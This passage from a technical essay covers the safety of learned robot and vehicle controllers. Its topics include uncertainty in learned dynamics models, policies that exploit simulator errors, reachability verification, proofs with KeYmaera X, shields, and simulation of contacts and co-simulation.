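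The bound fails at a jump. Suppose two landing drones descend at 1 metre per second, one a millimetre below the other. Just after the lower one bounces, it is rising at 0.8 metres per second while the other is still falling at 1. The drones started 0.001 metres apart and their velocities now differ by 1.8 metres per second, so L would have to be at least 1,800. For a gap of a thousandth of a millimetre, L would have to be at least 1.8 million, and because the gap can be arbitrarily small, no finite L works for every pair of states.

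The two drones' trajectories soon converge again after a bounce, but not after one drone's rotor tip clears the edge of the parapet and the other's clips it. The bound can still be useful between jumps. As long as the predicted rollout stays further from every guard than the accumulated error, the real system cannot have jumped when the model did not.

### Learning the model from data

The simplest way to use data is to keep a physical equation and fit its parameters. Yang and colleagues model the extra lift at height h as a fraction g₂/(h² + g₁) of thrust and fit the constants g₁ and g₂ to their measurements. The uncertainty is then a range for each constant, which is meaningful only if the equation has the right form.

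A more flexible method adds a learned correction to the physics:

next state = physical model(state, action) + learned correction(state, action).

The correction can only use information it receives. *Real-time Neural-MPC* (2022) tested this with a drone flying about 2 centimetres above a table. Adding a map of the surface height to the network's inputs reduced the vertical tracking error by 72% close to the table. Building in physics can also reduce the amount of training data needed. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023) combined tyre physics with learned terms and used three minutes of data, while *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024) trained a small network on about 30 minutes of driving. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison suggests but does not prove that the physics reduced the data needed.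 An ordinary correction network outputs a single value with no indication of how reliable it is.

A Gaussian process gives a mean and a variance for an unknown function at every point. It starts from a probability distribution over possible functions, usually smooth ones, and narrows it with each measurement. The variance grows with distance from the data. Ojala uses a Gaussian process to estimate friction along a recorded drive, fitting a curve through only the moments when a tyre slipped enough to reveal its grip. In simulation, this method estimated friction more accurately than common methods that run while the car is driving.

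For larger problems, researchers often use an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on different samples of the data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble's output. Each network predicts a variance, which represents randomness that more data would not remove, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data.

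Both numbers can be badly wrong. In the ANYmal software, training compares the true value y with a random sample from the network's prediction, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average squared error is

(μ − y)² + σ².

The network can always reduce this by making σ smaller, even when the robot's motion is random. In the released model, the actual error one step ahead was 1,827 times the predicted standard deviation.

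Disagreement among the five networks tended to be larger where the prediction error was larger, but it greatly understated the size of the error. After 100 steps, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90, but the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. One reason is that the networks shared 89% of their parameters. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated, though their standard deviations were still far too small.

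Smooth models are particularly poor at representing jumps. Suppose a road changes from dry (μ = 0.82) to snow (μ = 0.24) at the 100-metre mark, and the only measurements are at 90 and 110 metres. A Gaussian process with a smooth curve estimates 0.53 at the boundary, a value that occurs nowhere on the road. Its variance doesn't reflect the jump either, because once the hyperparameters are fixed, the variance depends on the locations and noise of the measurements, not on their values.

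Neural networks blur jumps in a similar way, because the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average outcome. If half the landings from nearly identical positions hit the ground at 1 metre per second and half at 4.4, that prediction is 2.7 metres per second. The networks in an ensemble may all learn this average, in which case they disagree little where the model is wrong.

### Policies that exploit their simulator

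Training favours any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that does so only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and simulator errors shift their scores randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring policy will appear about 25 points better than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this "Simulation Optimization Bias" and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot.

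Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy chooses which states to visit. Suppose a simulator checks for collisions every 20 milliseconds. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 centimetres between checks, so it can sometimes pass through a parapet 8 centimetres thick. Random flying would rarely reveal the fault, but if the route through the parapet is shorter, training will reward the policy for taking it.

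Policies can also exploit measures meant to prevent exploitation. The ANYmal software subtracts the ensemble's disagreement from the reward to keep policies away from states that the model predicts poorly. Singh found that in simulators with more disagreement than the original, policies learned to end their simulated runs immediately, which also ended the penalty.

A more accurate simulator does not necessarily produce a better policy. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on data from a separate physics simulation. All 18 predicted motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The study covers one robot walking on flat ground, entirely in simulation, so the proportion may not hold for other machines.

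A common defence against modelling errors is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, so a policy cannot rely on one exact set of errors. Muratore and colleagues trained policies this way and used them on two real systems without further training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead represents modelling errors as disturbing forces chosen by an opponent. Both methods protect mainly against the kinds of error the designer included.

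### Where a learned model can be trusted

Frauenknecht and colleagues limit exploitation by restricting where the model is used. They start from the inequality

real return ≥ predicted return − C,

where the return is the total discounted reward. C depends on how long the simulated rollouts are and on the model's largest error in the region they visit. Shorter rollouts reduce C, but they also hide the long-term consequences of an action. The group therefore stops a rollout when either of two limits is exceeded: the uncertainty at the current step, or the total uncertainty accumulated since the start.

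They applied the method to the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its controller reacts quickly. After 11 minutes of data from the real robot, the learned policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller that plans with equations. In a separate application, a learned safety filter cut failures during training by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. The group says the filter offers no rigorous guarantee.

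The approach depends on uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. Singh's results partly support this. Disagreement still tracked error, with a correlation of 0.42, when comparisons were limited to the same rollout and the same number of steps. Other warning signals did poorly. A check on whether predicted joint angles matched predicted joint speeds was barely better than chance at detecting when a prediction had become useless.

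Recalibration helps with typical errors more than with large ones. Singh multiplied the predicted standard deviation by a separate factor for each prediction length, which brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation close to the correct 68%. But after 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. Large errors were thus about three times as common as predicted, and they are the most likely to cause an accident.

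### How much deviation a policy tolerates

Engineers can also keep the model unchanged and ask how far the real system could differ from it before the policy becomes unsafe. Zhang and colleagues define a policy's tolerance as the largest set of parameter values for which every rollout meets the safety requirement. Calculating this set exactly is impractical, so they search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation.

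The search has two levels. The upper level selects a set of parameters, such as a heavier car or a stronger wind. The lower level runs the policy with those parameters up to 100 times, searching for the rollout with the smallest safety margin. If a distance must stay above 3 metres and falls to 5, the margin is 2. A negative margin means the requirement was violated. The upper level uses these margins to select each next set, for 100 sets in total.

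The team tested six simulated systems. The table gives the smallest deviation that any of their search methods found to cause a violation, measured as a normalised distance from the original parameters.

| System | What varied | Smallest violating deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | 0.020 |
| Car on a circular track | Driving force, speed and steering response | 0.068 |
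| Cruise control | Car's mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | 0.110 |
| Car on a straight track | Speed and steering response | 0.156 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.256 |
| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.296 |

The distances depend on how the parameters are scaled, so they do not show that the lander's policy is the worst of the six. The direction of a deviation also matters. On the straight track, a deviation of 0.156 caused a violation, but another of 0.190 left the car with a positive margin. As with any falsification, the search may have missed a smaller violating deviation, and it only examines parameters that somebody chose to vary.

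### Sound decisions from a wrong model

An inaccurate model can still support a safe decision if its error has a known limit. A driver who knows only that μ is at least 0.24 can leave 85 metres for braking from 20 metres per second, which is enough even on snow. The same reasoning works near a jump. If accumulated error cannot exceed 10 centimetres, a drone whose planned path clears the parapet by 20 centimetres will not hit it. The drawback is excess caution, since on a dry road the car leaves a gap more than three times as long as it needs.

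*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) reduces this difficulty by using several models at once. Each candidate model comes with a proof of which actions are safe if that model is correct. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate that doesn't match the observed motion. As it discards candidates, more actions become available. In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may continue along the pavement or enter the crossing, and the car has to act safely for both possibilities until it can rule one out.

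The system provably stays safe if at least one of the original candidate models is accurate and an action that is safe under all remaining candidates is always available. In a simulated cruise-control task with an unknown error in the acceleration, the method had no collisions during 1,000 training runs. An earlier method that relied on a single model had 204.

Inaccurate simulators can also be useful for training. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) found that a simple simulator designed around the main sources of uncertainty produced better policies for a real robot pivoting an object than high-fidelity simulators did. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) argues that a simulator too inaccurate to produce a working policy may still produce one that collects useful data in the real world.

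The reply is convincing where engineers can justify the error limit. For friction, physical tests provide a plausible lower value. For rotor drag near the ground, an engineer could have allowed 10% either side of the standard equation's prediction and still missed the measured value by a wide margin. Engineers can detect such a mistake only under the conditions in which they take measurements, and Fulton and Platzer's proof likewise gives no safety guarantee if every candidate model is wrong.

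## What can be proved when equations are available

When engineers have equations for the machine and a bound on their error, they can try to prove that no rollout violates the safety requirement. The usual method is reachability analysis. The reachable set contains all states the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states, and the system is safe if none of those states is unsafe. Because reachability is undecidable for most hybrid systems, programs compute a larger set that contains the reachable one.

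### Enclosing every rollout

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable a range. For the landing drone, a box might contain all heights from 1.0 to 1.1 metres and all descent speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second. The calculation then repeats four steps:

1. Bound the policy's output, by finding a range of commands that includes the network's output for every state in the box.
2. Enclose the motion until the next sensor reading, for every state in the box and every command in the range.
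3. Check whether this enclosure contains an unsafe state.
4. Enclose the states possible at the next reading, and use the result as the new box.

The check has to include the time between readings, because a rotor tip could hit the parapet and be past it 20 milliseconds later.

A small network from Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, shows how the first step works. It has two inputs, x between 2 and 3 and y between 1 and 2, and its output is

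3σ(0.3x + 0.2y + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x + 0.5y + 0.2),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. All the weights are positive, so the output is lowest when both inputs are lowest and highest when both are highest. It therefore lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

If the 5 becomes −5, the two terms change in opposite directions. Bounding them separately and combining the extremes gives a range from −1.96 to −1.15. Those extremes cannot occur together, because both terms use the same x and y. The true range is −1.76 to −1.35, about half as wide.

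An enclosure that contains an unsafe state may reflect a real danger or only a loose bound, so the program reports the result as unknown. Proving that the system is unsafe requires an actual rollout that violates the requirement. The program CORA looks for one by simulating random runs. If a run appears to violate the requirement, CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of that run to check that numerical errors in the simulation did not cause the violation.

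### Why the enclosure grows

Loose bounds do more damage in a closed loop, because each cycle starts from the enclosure of the last. Suppose the landing drone's policy outputs a thrust directly and tries to hold a fixed descent speed. If d is the deviation from that speed, the policy adds an acceleration of −5d. After one cycle of 0.02 seconds, the deviation is

d − 0.02 × 5d = 0.9d,

so any error shrinks by 10% per cycle.

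A program that treats state and command separately gets the opposite result. If d starts between −0.1 and 0.1, the commands lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The program combines every deviation with every command, including 0.1 with 0.5, although the policy would respond to 0.1 with −0.5. The computed range therefore widens to −0.11 to 0.11 after one cycle and keeps growing by 10% per cycle. After one second it reaches 11.7 metres per second in each direction, while the real deviation is below 0.001.

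Dividing the starting range into ten parts makes each enclosure ten times narrower, but each still grows at the same rate and reaches 1.2 metres per second either side of its centre. Recording how the command depends on the state works better. In this example the dependence is exactly linear, so the program would recover the true range. For a real network, programs use a linear or polynomial approximation plus an error term, and the error terms can still accumulate.

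### Splitting at a guard

The drone's foot switch closes at a height of 2 millimetres. If the enclosure at some reading contains heights from 1 to 4 millimetres, the software changes to Contact in some of these states and stays in Descend in others. The program has to split the enclosure at 2 millimetres and follow each part with its own equations. If every part splits in two again at each of 20 readings, the program has to follow more than a million parts.

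Merging sets that are in the same mode limits their number but adds states that no rollout reaches. For example, just after touchdown, some of the drones in a set are rising at 0.8 metres per second while others are still falling at 1 metre per second. The smallest box around them also contains a drone hovering a millimetre above the pad.

Policies that choose from a list of actions cause the same problem at every boundary between actions. Ivanov and colleagues analysed a four-rotor drone whose network selects one of eight actions at each of 30 steps. The network imitated a conventional planning controller. The analysis had to follow every sequence of actions possible from the starting region, which was only 10 centimetres square. The team divided this region into 16 parts and proved that the drone would stay within 32 centimetres of its planned path, close enough to avoid the obstacles.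 Analysing each part took between 11 and 59 minutes.

### Verisig: a network as a hybrid system

Programs for analysing hybrid systems existed before anyone used them on neural networks. Verisig makes them usable by translating a sigmoid network into a hybrid system. It relies on the fact that the slope of a sigmoid is a simple function of its value, σ(1 − σ). Let z be the weighted sum that enters a unit, and let an artificial time t run from 0 to 1. The function g(t) = σ(tz) then starts at 0.5, follows

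dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g),

and equals σ(z) at t = 1. Solving this equation for one unit of artificial time thus gives the unit's output.

Each layer of the network becomes a mode in which all the layer's units follow such equations at once. When t reaches 1, a jump to the next mode computes the new weighted sums from the outputs and resets every g to 0.5 and t to 0. No real time passes for the machine during these steps. The translation is exact, so any over-approximation comes from Flow*, the program that analyses the resulting hybrid system.

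Ivanov and colleagues applied Verisig to Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. Researchers usually count the task as solved if the average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. The team tried to prove that the reward is at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

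The policy acts very differently at the two ends of this range, which made the enclosures too loose, so the team split the range into 13 intervals. Flow* proved the claim for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. Flow* failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a run from −0.6 then earned a reward of 88. The usual test could easily miss this. Only about five of 100 random trials would start in that interval, and a few rewards just under 90 barely change the average.

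### Four programs on twelve problems

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition in which developers run verification programs on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural-network controllers, a category with four programs and 12 problems. The networks are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The report names reinforcement learning as the training method only for the docking and navigation controllers. Most of the others learned by imitating an existing controller.

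The table gives the outcome and computing time for some of the problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | No result | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, 1 s | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | No result | Proved, 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | Unknown | No result | No result | Unknown |
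| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | No result | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables and has to reach a target altitude and stay there. CORA proved this about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting region into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting region 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. But CORA was the only one of the three that failed on the double pendulum.

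The navigation problem compares two ways of training a robot's controller to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Standard reinforcement learning updates the network from individual states, while the robust version updates it from small sets of states to account for uncertainty about the robot's state. All four programs verified the robust controller, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the standard one. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller, and CROWN-Reach about six times faster. The comparison involves one task and one controller of each kind, so the speed-up may differ for other tasks or controllers.

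In the docking problem, a spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for each metre between it and its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Some starting states are also very close to the limit. In the worst case, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a 2% overestimate of its speed would make it appear to break the limit. JuliaReach proved the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

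Controllers that act frequently are also difficult to verify, because each cycle adds error. In the cart-pole problem, a controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds. CORA was the only program to verify this controller, and it succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the volume.

The immrax results can't be compared directly with those of the other three programs because immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously. Under this assumption, it found that a controller for a single pendulum violates its requirement. The other programs proved that the same controller meets the requirement when commands are updated every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be right because they describe different closed loops.

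*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outcomes hardly changed from the previous year, when five programs ran on the same 12 problems. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Nine networks and a pilot

VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP problem, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of nine neural networks. Every second, one network scores nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb", and the system issues the highest-scoring one. That advisory determines which network runs next, so it acts as a discrete mode alongside the aircraft's continuous motion.

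Neither CORA nor JuliaReach could handle this structure directly, so their developers wrote custom algorithms. CROWN-Reach avoided splitting the set by bounding the networks' scores and checking that only one advisory was possible at each step.

The requirement also covers every acceleration the pilot may choose. With up to three options per second, there can be as many as 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. The competition lets developers simplify this by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle option, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The second assumption may not cover the worst case, because an acceleration that keeps the aircraft further apart now could lead to worse advice later.

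In each test, the other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical separation has to stay above 100 feet. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all the results:

| Initial descent rate (feet per second) | Middle option | Closest option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The violations at 28.5 feet per second provide little evidence about the networks, because no advice could meet the requirement. Even if the pilot immediately applied the strongest upward acceleration the rules allow, a third of gravity, a separation of 133 feet would shrink to about 97 within two seconds. A violation is also not yet a near mid-air collision, which requires the aircraft to be close both horizontally and vertically. When the test ends, they are still 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

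### Proofs without a time limit

Most of these proofs cover a few seconds. Engineers can cover a trip of any length with a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. Suppose a car is a distance p from a wall, and its controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. The controller may choose only velocities for which p + Tv > 0. If p is positive at one decision, it is still positive at the next, where the same argument applies.

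Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used this reasoning for a car that follows another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which checks each step of a proof. Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the following car, and x₂ and v₂ those of the car ahead. The follower can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, while the car ahead can brake with at most B. Both have length L. The loop invariant requires

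x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

which means that the cars would not touch even if both braked to a stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 5, B = 8 and L = 5. The follower needs 90 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56, so their positions must differ by at least 39 metres. If the controller might not act again for a second, the follower needs another 30 metres to hold its speed, so it may do so only above 69 metres. Between 39 and 69 metres, a controller that can accelerate, hold its speed or brake has to brake. Below 39 metres, the proof gives no guarantee.

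Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller that obeys such rules never causes a collision with the car ahead, for any trip length and any permitted values of the constants. They then used NCubeV, a program that finds every region of inputs where a network breaks a rule, to check a network trained by reinforcement learning. It found 14,917 such regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. The network had performed flawlessly in its normal simulation, where other cars rarely brake hard.

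The team trained a second network with frequent emergency braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rules, and simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. NCubeV searches for dangerous starting points, so these counts are not failure rates. The two results are compatible because, even with no crashes in 1,000 runs, the crash rate under the test conditions could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

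Some of the crashes were artefacts of the simulator. In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps, but in almost all of these cases the car still crashed when the network controlled it.

The simulator also did not match its written specification. Its default "brake" action lowers the target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would "brake" to a target of 15 m/s and speed up. The team had to train its networks with a different setting in which braking always slows the car. Even a correct proof would not have applied to the default controller, because the proof assumed a different meaning of "brake".

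### From proved regions to a failure probability

A proof often succeeds for most starting conditions and fails for the rest. Dong and colleagues proposed weighting such local reachability results by the operational profile to obtain a reliability figure for the whole system. In its simplest form, the idea is to divide the starting conditions into regions and try to prove each one safe. If region i occurs with probability pᵢ in use, then

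P(fail) ≤ the sum of pᵢ over all regions without a proof.

In Mountain Car, for example, the starting position is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, and the 12 intervals with a proved reward of at least 90 cover 95% of that range. The probability of a reward below 90 is therefore at most 5%. If 30% of real starts fell in the remaining interval, the bound would be 30% with the same policy and proofs.

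Testing can tighten the bound. If rollouts from the unproved interval showed that at most one in ten fails, the bound on the overall failure rate would drop from 5% to 0.5%. The new bound would hold only at the test's confidence level, but the tests would need to cover just the unproved 5% of starts.

The number of regions limits the approach. Wind, battery charge and sensor error also affect a drone's safety, so the regions have to cover them. Dividing each of six quantities into ten ranges gives a million regions. At ten minutes per proof, as in Mountain Car, the proofs would take 19 years of computing time, although many computers could share the work.

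### Repairing the controller

A failed proof can also show engineers what to change. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dangerous action may come many steps before the violation. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop when it first gets near an obstacle. The paper's method, ReachECO, works backwards from the unsafe state until it finds a step where a different action lets the system continue safely.

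ReachECO works on controllers that divide the states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. Engineers can change the action in one cell without affecting the others, whereas retraining a network may cause new failures elsewhere. One navigation controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The changes may have removed rare failures, or they may only have steered the controller away from states where the computed bounds on its behaviour were too loose to prove safety.

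Kresse and colleagues also verified three docking controllers all the way to the target. Their controllers are digital circuits built from lookup tables, so the result does not solve the ARCH-COMP problem, which concerns a conventional neural network.

### Building a shield from a model

A shield leaves the policy unchanged but replaces any action judged unsafe. Prebet and colleagues built shields from their proved rules. When the car ahead braked hard and the follower's brakes were at their weakest, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a shield. With a shield that braked whenever the network's chosen action broke a rule, it never crashed. A second shield, which substituted the network's highest-scoring permitted action, also prevented every crash. Both shields rely on the backup still working when the switch happens, which the loop invariant guarantees within the model.

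Deriving such rules by hand takes expertise. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, generate a shield automatically from a simulation model. Their main example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a controller decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when it is at least 4 metres high. The ball must never come to rest. The construction has five steps:

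1. Divide all combinations of height and velocity into small cells.
2. For each cell and each action, list the cells where the ball could be 0.1 seconds later.
3. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
4. Mark every cell in which each available action could lead to a marked cell, and repeat until no new cells qualify.
5. In each remaining cell, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a marked cell.

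The fourth step always finishes because the number of cells is finite. If the ball starts in an unmarked cell, the permitted actions keep it safe indefinitely, provided the lists from the second step are complete. Completing the lists requires a reachability calculation for every cell and action, which takes a long time.

Brorholt and colleagues replace this calculation with sampling. They simulate 0.1 seconds of motion from a regular grid of points in each cell, for example four heights by four velocities, and list the cells where the simulations end. For random effects, such as how much speed the ball loses in a bounce, they can use the worst value. If the samples miss a cell that the ball can reach, the shield may permit an unsafe action.

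The team computed a shield in 19 minutes, using 3.6 million cells and 16 samples in each. The rigorous version, computed with JuliaReach, took 41 hours. A faster rigorous computation with larger time steps took more than 24 hours and gave the false result that the ball could not be kept safe from its starting state.

The team tested the sampled shields with a policy that chose actions at random, because a trained policy might rarely need the shield. With 900,000 cells and four samples in each, the shield let through an unsafe run. With 16 samples per cell, it had no failures in a million runs, which puts the failure probability below about 5 in a million at 99% confidence. This bound applies to the random policy. A trained policy might do worse if an action that the shield wrongly permits also earns a high reward, since training would then favour it.

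More samples can make a shield less useful. For a voltage converter with coarse cells, a grid with two sample points per variable produced a shield with no failures in testing. With three or four points per variable, the calculation found no safe action from the starting state. Extra samples can only add entries to the lists, which can only reduce the set of permitted actions. Using smaller cells solved the problem but increased the computation time.

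When the shield is introduced also matters. In a cruise-control task, a policy trained with the shield had a 39% lower cost than one given the shield only after training. The second policy had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked. Penalties for unsafe behaviour during training reduced violations but did not reliably prevent them.

The method works best for systems with few variables. With 100 divisions per variable, the ball, which has two variables, needs 10,000 cells, and a quadrotor with 12 variables needs 10²⁴. Some shields avoid this problem by acting on a learned estimate of risk, but they lose the guarantee that a complete list of transitions would give.

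### The shield as a new mode

A shield changes the closed loop it protects. In the hybrid automaton, it adds a mode in which the backup controller acts, a guard for entering that mode, and a guard for leaving it. Any claim about the system has to cover these additions.

In the car-following example, if the policy always selects holding speed, the controlled car does so when the gap is above 69 metres, and the shield makes it brake when the gap is smaller. Behind a slower car, it may switch repeatedly between holding its speed and braking. It will not hit the car ahead, but the repeated braking could endanger a car behind. Prebet and colleagues proved separate rules for a car ahead, where the backup is to brake, and for a car behind, where the backup is to accelerate. These backups can conflict when there are cars both ahead and behind.

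Interventions can also make other failures more likely. A shield that aborts landings near the parapet might double the fraction of the landing drone's attempts that end in a go-around. Three go-arounds in a row, which leave the battery too low, would then be eight times as likely.

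## Hybrid simulation: computing motion and events together

The proofs in the previous section worked for fairly small networks in simple environments. A simulator computes one rollout at a time, so engineers can simulate a complete car with cameras, traffic and a large network, but they learn only what happened in the runs they tried. The simulator also introduces errors, and many of the worst occur at jumps.

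In control engineering, "hybrid simulation" means computing continuous motion and discrete events together. Earthquake engineers use the term for a test that joins a physical part, such as a steel column, to a simulation of the rest of the building. Car and aircraft engineers usually call tests with physical parts "hardware in the loop".

### Locating an event

A simulator for a hybrid automaton repeats five steps:

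1. Integrate the current mode's equations of motion over a short time step.
2. Test whether any guard became true during the step.
3. If one did, go back and locate the moment when it happened.
4. Apply the reset at that moment and switch to the new mode.
5. Restart the integration from the new state.

Suppose the landing drone is 13 millimetres above the pad and sinking at a steady 1 metre per second, and the time step is 20 milliseconds. The integration puts the drone 7 millimetres below the surface at the end of the step, so it must have touched the pad during the step. The simulator repeatedly halves the interval to find the moment of contact. After 10 milliseconds the drone is still 3 millimetres above the pad, and after 15 it is 2 millimetres below, so the contact lies between those times. Ten halvings locate it to within 0.02 milliseconds. The simulator then changes the velocity from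 −1 to 0.8 metres per second and computes the remaining 7 milliseconds, after which the drone is 5.6 millimetres above the pad.

The simulator has to search only for events that depend on the state, such as a bounce. The software reads its sensors at times fixed in advance, so the simulator can end a step exactly at each of those times.

The guard test usually compares only the two ends of a step, so it can miss a guard that becomes true and then false again within the step. Suppose the drone is in Go-around, accelerating upwards at 2 metres per second squared, and a rotor tip dips just below the top of the parapet before climbing away. A dip of 0.1 millimetres lasts 20 milliseconds, so a simulator with 20-millisecond steps can miss any shallower dip. This error hardly matters because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the parapet's height. Missing a collision matters much more when a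 fast drone passes through a thin parapet between two checks, as in the earlier example. A simulator can avoid this by testing the whole path between two positions, or by taking shorter steps near obstacles.

Many simulators for games and robots don't search for the exact time of each contact. They advance by a fixed step and handle whatever contacts exist when it ends. This takes less computation when contacts are frequent, as they are for a walking robot or a car on gravel. It also prevents the simulation from getting stuck on infinitely many bounces, as an event-by-event simulator can, because a fixed number of steps always covers one second. However, the timing of each contact can be wrong by up to one step, and the force is often wrong as well.

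### The force of a landing

An instantaneous bounce has no contact force to compare with the strength of a leg. To calculate a contact force, many simulators use compliant contact, which treats the surface as a stiff spring that pushes back harder the deeper an object sinks into it.

Take a drone with a mass m of 1 kilogram that lands at a speed v of 2 metres per second on a surface with a stiffness k of 10,000 newtons per metre. Ignoring gravity, the drone sinks until the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy:

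½mv² = ½kd²

Both sides equal 2 joules, so the depth d is 2 centimetres and the peak force kd is 200 newtons. The contact lasts π√(m/k), or 31 milliseconds, and a perfectly elastic spring sends the drone back up at 2 metres per second.

If a simulator takes 20-millisecond steps and one begins just as the drone reaches the surface, the spring isn't yet pushing, so the drone moves 4 centimetres before the simulator calculates a new force. That force is 400 newtons, twice the true peak. The spring now stores 8 joules, although the drone landed with only 2 joules of kinetic energy. A common integration method updates the velocity from the current force and then the position from the new velocity. With this method, the drone leaves the pad at 6 metres per second.

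The result also depends on when in the step the drone touches down. Over all possible heights at the start of the step, the computed rebound speed ranges from about 0.7 to 6 metres per second. In three out of four touchdowns, the drone rebounds faster than it arrived. It would then come down again at more than 2 metres per second and violate its safety requirement, purely because of the time step. With 1-millisecond steps, the peak force and the rebound speed are both within 1% of the true values.

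Implicit integration methods, which use the force at the end of the step, stay stable with longer steps but make the opposite error. In the same landing with a 20-millisecond step, the computed peak force is 80 newtons and the drone leaves the pad at only 0.24 metres per second. An engineer who saw only this result would conclude that the pad absorbs nearly all of the impact.

Stiffer surfaces need shorter simulation steps. If the pad were 100 times as stiff, the peak force would be 2,000 newtons and the contact would last 3 milliseconds, so the steps would have to be a tenth as long for the same accuracy. Developers sometimes soften the ground instead to save time. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the peak force drops to 63 newtons and the drone sinks 6 centimetres into the pad. This does little harm if the requirement limits the impact speed, but it is badly misleading for predicting whether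 a leg will break.

### Joining separate simulators

A ship or a car contains parts from many suppliers, each with its own simulation tools. In co-simulation, separate simulators each compute one part and exchange values at set times, called communication points. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, starts each simulator and passes the values on. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the exchange as

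inputs at time tᵢ = connection table × outputs at time tᵢ,

where the table specifies which output feeds which input. The time between two communication points is the macro step. Each simulator can take many smaller steps of its own within it, but it learns nothing new from the others until the next exchange.

This delay can add energy. Suppose one simulator computes the drone's motion and another computes the force from the pad, both with perfect accuracy, but the force arrives 1 millisecond late. The force is then slightly too weak while the drone sinks, because it belongs to a shallower depth, and slightly too strong while the drone rises. Both errors speed up the rebound, and the drone from the previous example leaves at 2.34 metres per second, about 17% too fast.

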